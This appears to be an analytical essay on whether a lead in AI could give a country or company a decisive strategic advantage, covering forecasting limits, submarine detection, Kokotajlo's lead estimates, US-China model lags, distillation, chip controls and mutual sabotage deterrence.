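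Planning further ahead than an opponent helps more in a game than in a war. If a planner's forecast of each step is right 90 per cent of the time and errors are independent, a seven-step forecast is right only 48 per cent of the time. Much of that error comes from missing information, which better reasoning can't supply. An opponent that knows it can't plan as far ahead can also keep reserves and avoid commitments that are hard to reverse.

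### Submarines and faster science

The OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues gives the clearest example of an advantage that arrives too fast to counter, in a thought experiment about submarines. The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on missile submarines that are very hard to find. If undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 it will reach the level otherwise expected in 2130, long after the last Columbia-class submarine has retired. A navy can't redesign and replace a fleet of submarines in ten years, so in the model's terms a counter that requires new hulls takes decades.

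The example has some basis in science. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and detectors made from superconductors can sense extremely small disturbances. Existing superconductors work only at very low temperatures, so they are awkward to use at sea. Pruet and colleagues report that AI is beginning to show promise in the search for superconductors that would work at higher temperatures, but as of February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

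Even a breakthrough in detector sensitivity would bring diminishing returns, because a submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of distance. A detector 1,000 times as sensitive can find a submarine only ten times as far away, and background noise reduces the gain further. A detector with a range of ten kilometres covers about 314 square kilometres, so continuous coverage of ten million square kilometres of ocean would require building, powering and maintaining around 32,000 of them.

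The submarine's owner also has quicker options than building a new fleet. It could use decoys, reduce the magnetism of existing hulls or keep its boats in waters its own forces guard, and AI could help with all three. The example is persuasive about equipment that takes decades to replace, but it assumes the tenfold speed-up in research and leaves out most countermeasures.

Nobody knows how realistic the tenfold figure is. Pruet and colleagues contrast the views of Microsoft's head and two AI researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan. Microsoft hopes to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, while Kapoor and Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down by helping people get good predictions out of wrong theories. So far, AI has progressed fastest in fields that need no laboratory.

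### Thirty years ahead

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried to work out from history how long a lead in AI would have to be to give its holder a decisive advantage. He started from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's prediction that the arrival of AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Many people took this to mean that no single project could dominate, because progress would be gradual and shared among many competitors.

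Kokotajlo compared military strength across time using chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage gives about a 90 per cent chance of winning. He thought that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier. By his account, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910.

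If a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a three-year lead would be enough in a world that moved ten times as fast, and a lead of about four months would be enough in one that moved 100 times as fast. Technology companies often have leads of that length. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project would become able to take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even if progress was gradual.

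Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country had managed this before. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled the blueprints out. He thought an AI project could keep secrets better because it is much smaller than a national economy and would need to keep them for only a few years. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

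The historical comparison leaves out fuel supply. The world produced far less oil in 1910 than in 1939, so a German army sent back from 1939 to 1910 might soon have run out of fuel.

### What Kokotajlo got wrong

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* ("DSA" means decisive strategic advantage).

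Suppose the leading project has 90 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 30 ideas a year. The lead is then three years. If the rival starts gaining 300 a year, the same 90 ideas give a lead of less than four months, and the leader would need 900 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

Whether it can get them depends on where its ideas come from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their discoveries secret to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance grows only slightly, and the gap in seconds shrinks sharply.

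The table shows the two extremes for a project that starts three years ahead before research speeds up tenfold.

| Source of the leader's new ideas | Lead after the speed-up | Equivalent at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Its own secret research | 3 years | 30 years |
| Almost entirely public research | About 4 months | 3 years |

Only the first row gives the 30-year lead that Kokotajlo's argument requires. He concluded that a decisive advantage becomes less likely as progress is shared more widely. He still thought that leads of four months to three years were common and would be enough if a project could keep them. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a fast period could probably gain a decisive advantage. He also thought such an advantage was probably more likely with AI than in the past, because spying and leaks would not speed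 up as much as research.

The correction turns a vague argument about history into a question people can investigate, which is how much of a leading developer's progress its rivals can also use. The leading companies of 2026 seem to fall between the two extremes. They keep many of their training methods secret, but they buy similar chips, read the same published research and sell access to their models.

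So far, no leading AI company has moved beyond the reach of the others. According to Epoch AI, thirteen reasoning models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and August 2026. Ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. At the end of that period, Anthropic's best model was less than one point ahead of OpenAI's, or about three weeks of progress at the usual rate. But all three companies are American, so we can learn little from their rivalry about the United States' lead over other countries.

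### What slows the leader down

If AI produces a new weapon design every three months, testing and production could simply delay the resulting advantages, or they could limit how often those advantages arrive. If each design takes two years to test and build but the test ranges and factories can handle many designs at once, new advantages still arrive every three months after an initial two-year delay. If they can handle only one new system a year, the leader gains one advantage a year, however many designs it has.

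A delay in fielding a weapon, even by itself, helps a rival with good spies. If the weapon takes two years to field and the counter takes nine months, a rival that learns of the design at the start can have the counter ready before the weapon appears.

Defenders can use AI too. If AI speeds up both new advantages and counters fourfold, the average number of uncountered advantages falls back to 0.75, as in the last row of the first table. If the follower's weaker AI only doubles the speed of its counters, the average is 1.5. That is more than the leader had before AI, but half what it would have against a rival without AI.

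Even a software countermeasure can reach users too late. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, had turned fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users, who were still exposed. The attacks didn't require the most advanced American model.

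### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch's scores allow a direct estimate of the lag. The table lists several of the strongest Chinese models, each with the first record-setting American model that scored higher.

| Chinese model | Released | Score | First American record above it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | December 2024 | 1 month |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | April 2025 | 7 months |
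| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | August 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | December 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | March 2026 | 4 months |

Kimi K3 was about five points below the American record when it came out. At 14 points a year, that also implies a lag of a little over four months. Uncertainty in the scores could easily change any single estimate by a month or two.

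These figures understate China's lag because they measure it on release day, when it is shortest. The day before Kimi K3 appeared, the best Chinese model was Qwen3.7-Max, and an American model had passed its score seven months earlier. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI measured the lag on every day since 2023 and found that it averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Most leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. But that estimate counts a model as having caught up even when it is probably still slightly worse. Under a stricter test, the lag was six months. The average difference in score was eight points, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate.

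Public benchmarks probably make the followers look better than they are, because developers can tune their models to those benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. An army's problems are more like private benchmarks, since no developer has seen them in advance.

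Percentage differences in test scores are a poor measure of a lead and can make this gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) says that Stanford University's annual AI Index put the top models of the two countries only 2.7 per cent apart. Kimi K3's score was only 3 per cent below the record, yet American developers took about four months to cover that distance.

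If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 129 days, a country with a five-month lead has AI that can complete tasks about 2.3 times as long as its rival's AI can. With a ten-month lead, the tasks are about five times as long. If the length doubled every 65 days instead, a five-month lead would be enough for tasks five times as long. But a five-month lead disappears if the leader's army takes five months longer than its rival's to put each model into service.

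### Distillation, chips and hidden models

Whether the lag stays this short depends partly on *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A follower can use it to learn from a leading model without stealing the model. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

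The American and Chinese governments disagree about how much distillation matters. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique, while an unnamed American official said the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. The American view implies that the Chinese lag would grow quickly if US companies could block distillation, but the United States would gain much less if Chinese companies' own research matters more.

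Distillation also weakens Kokotajlo's original argument. He expected leading projects to "go quiet" and live on investors' money while they kept their discoveries to themselves. But the cost of training has risen so much that the leading companies also need revenue from customers, and rivals can learn from every model they sell. A government could pay a company to stop selling its best models, but the company would lose some of the income that funds the next ones.

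The United States is also restricting Chinese firms' access to advanced AI chips. Since 19 November 2026 companies have needed a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries because they could not import them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

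Less frequent releases would lengthen the lag even if each new model were no further behind at release than before. Suppose each model is four months behind at release. If releases come every six months, the lag rises to ten months before the next one and averages seven. If they come every 12 months, it rises to 16 months and averages ten. With less computing power, new models would probably also be further behind at release.

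Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says the long-term path of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Developers who give their models away may struggle to pay for ever larger training runs. Interconnects has also described open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep gaining the ability to do more valuable work.

The American lead could be longer than any public estimate. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or competitive reasons. If the best unreleased American model is four months ahead of the best released one, and Chinese companies release their models immediately, a five-month gap between released models means an actual gap of nine months. Chinese companies could also be holding models back, but those that publish their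 models' weights to attract users have less reason to wait. An unreleased model gives a government no military advantage until its developer lets the armed forces use it.

None of these estimates comes close to Kokotajlo's 30 years at the current pace of military technology. A nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of progress at today's pace if weapons research ran ten times as fast, and 75 years if it ran 100 times as fast. The case for a decisive lead therefore depends on a speed-up in military research that nobody has observed, and on the leader staying nine months ahead while it happens.

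### Fear of a decisive lead

A government can fear a rival's decisive lead in AI without proof of one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, predict that such fear will lead states to sabotage one another's AI projects. They think a state trying to build superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of the AI, and might be able to dominate everyone else if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop it early, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

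*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the leading AI powers are already in a situation it calls *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, none should attempt one.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dominance that a state might fear. The first would let a country defeat its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear weapons intact. The second, a "strategic monopoly", would also remove their nuclear deterrent, for example by exposing every submarine and mobile missile launcher. A nuclear-armed state might put up with the first but would have a much stronger motive to prevent the second.

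A rough calculation shows how a belief alone could lead to an attack. Suppose a government thinks it would lose 100 units if a rival gained a decisive lead, and 20 units from sabotaging the rival and suffering the retaliation. If sabotage is sure to work, the government expects to gain by attacking whenever it thinks the chance of a decisive lead is above 20 per cent. If sabotage works only half the time, the threshold is 40 per cent. Because the decision depends on the government's estimate and not the true chance, a government that believed the chance was 50 per cent when it was really 2 per cent would accept a loss of 20 units to avoid an expected loss of two.

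Fear of a rival's weapons has only sometimes led to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. Israel did bomb an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An open attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be far riskier. Covert sabotage is more plausible because the attacker could deny it.

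Mutual assured AI malfunction would probably be less stable than nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that wants to stop a decisive AI project has to act beforehand, based on guesses about secret research. It may not recognise the danger in time, or it may mistake an ordinary commercial project for a bid to dominate the world. Damaging a data centre also leaves the researchers' knowledge intact, so the victim could rebuild in a better-protected place.

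Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear warnings about which actions would provoke which responses, data centres built far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them. Openness would calm a rival if the lead was small but confirm its fears if the lead was large, so a government that was far ahead would have a strong reason to refuse it.

A race for a decisive lead can be harmful even if no such lead is possible. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, argues that the United States and China could both end up worse off, with more powerful weapons and deeper suspicion but neither side able to dominate. An American project to achieve dominance might also provoke the Chinese effort that its supporters say they are responding to.

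Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to prepare for the possibility of a decisive lead in AI, whereas Weisiger expects the rewards of being first to be small and concludes that states have less reason to race. Even if he is right about the technology, conflict could still occur, because a rival that believes a decisive lead is possible will act on that belief.
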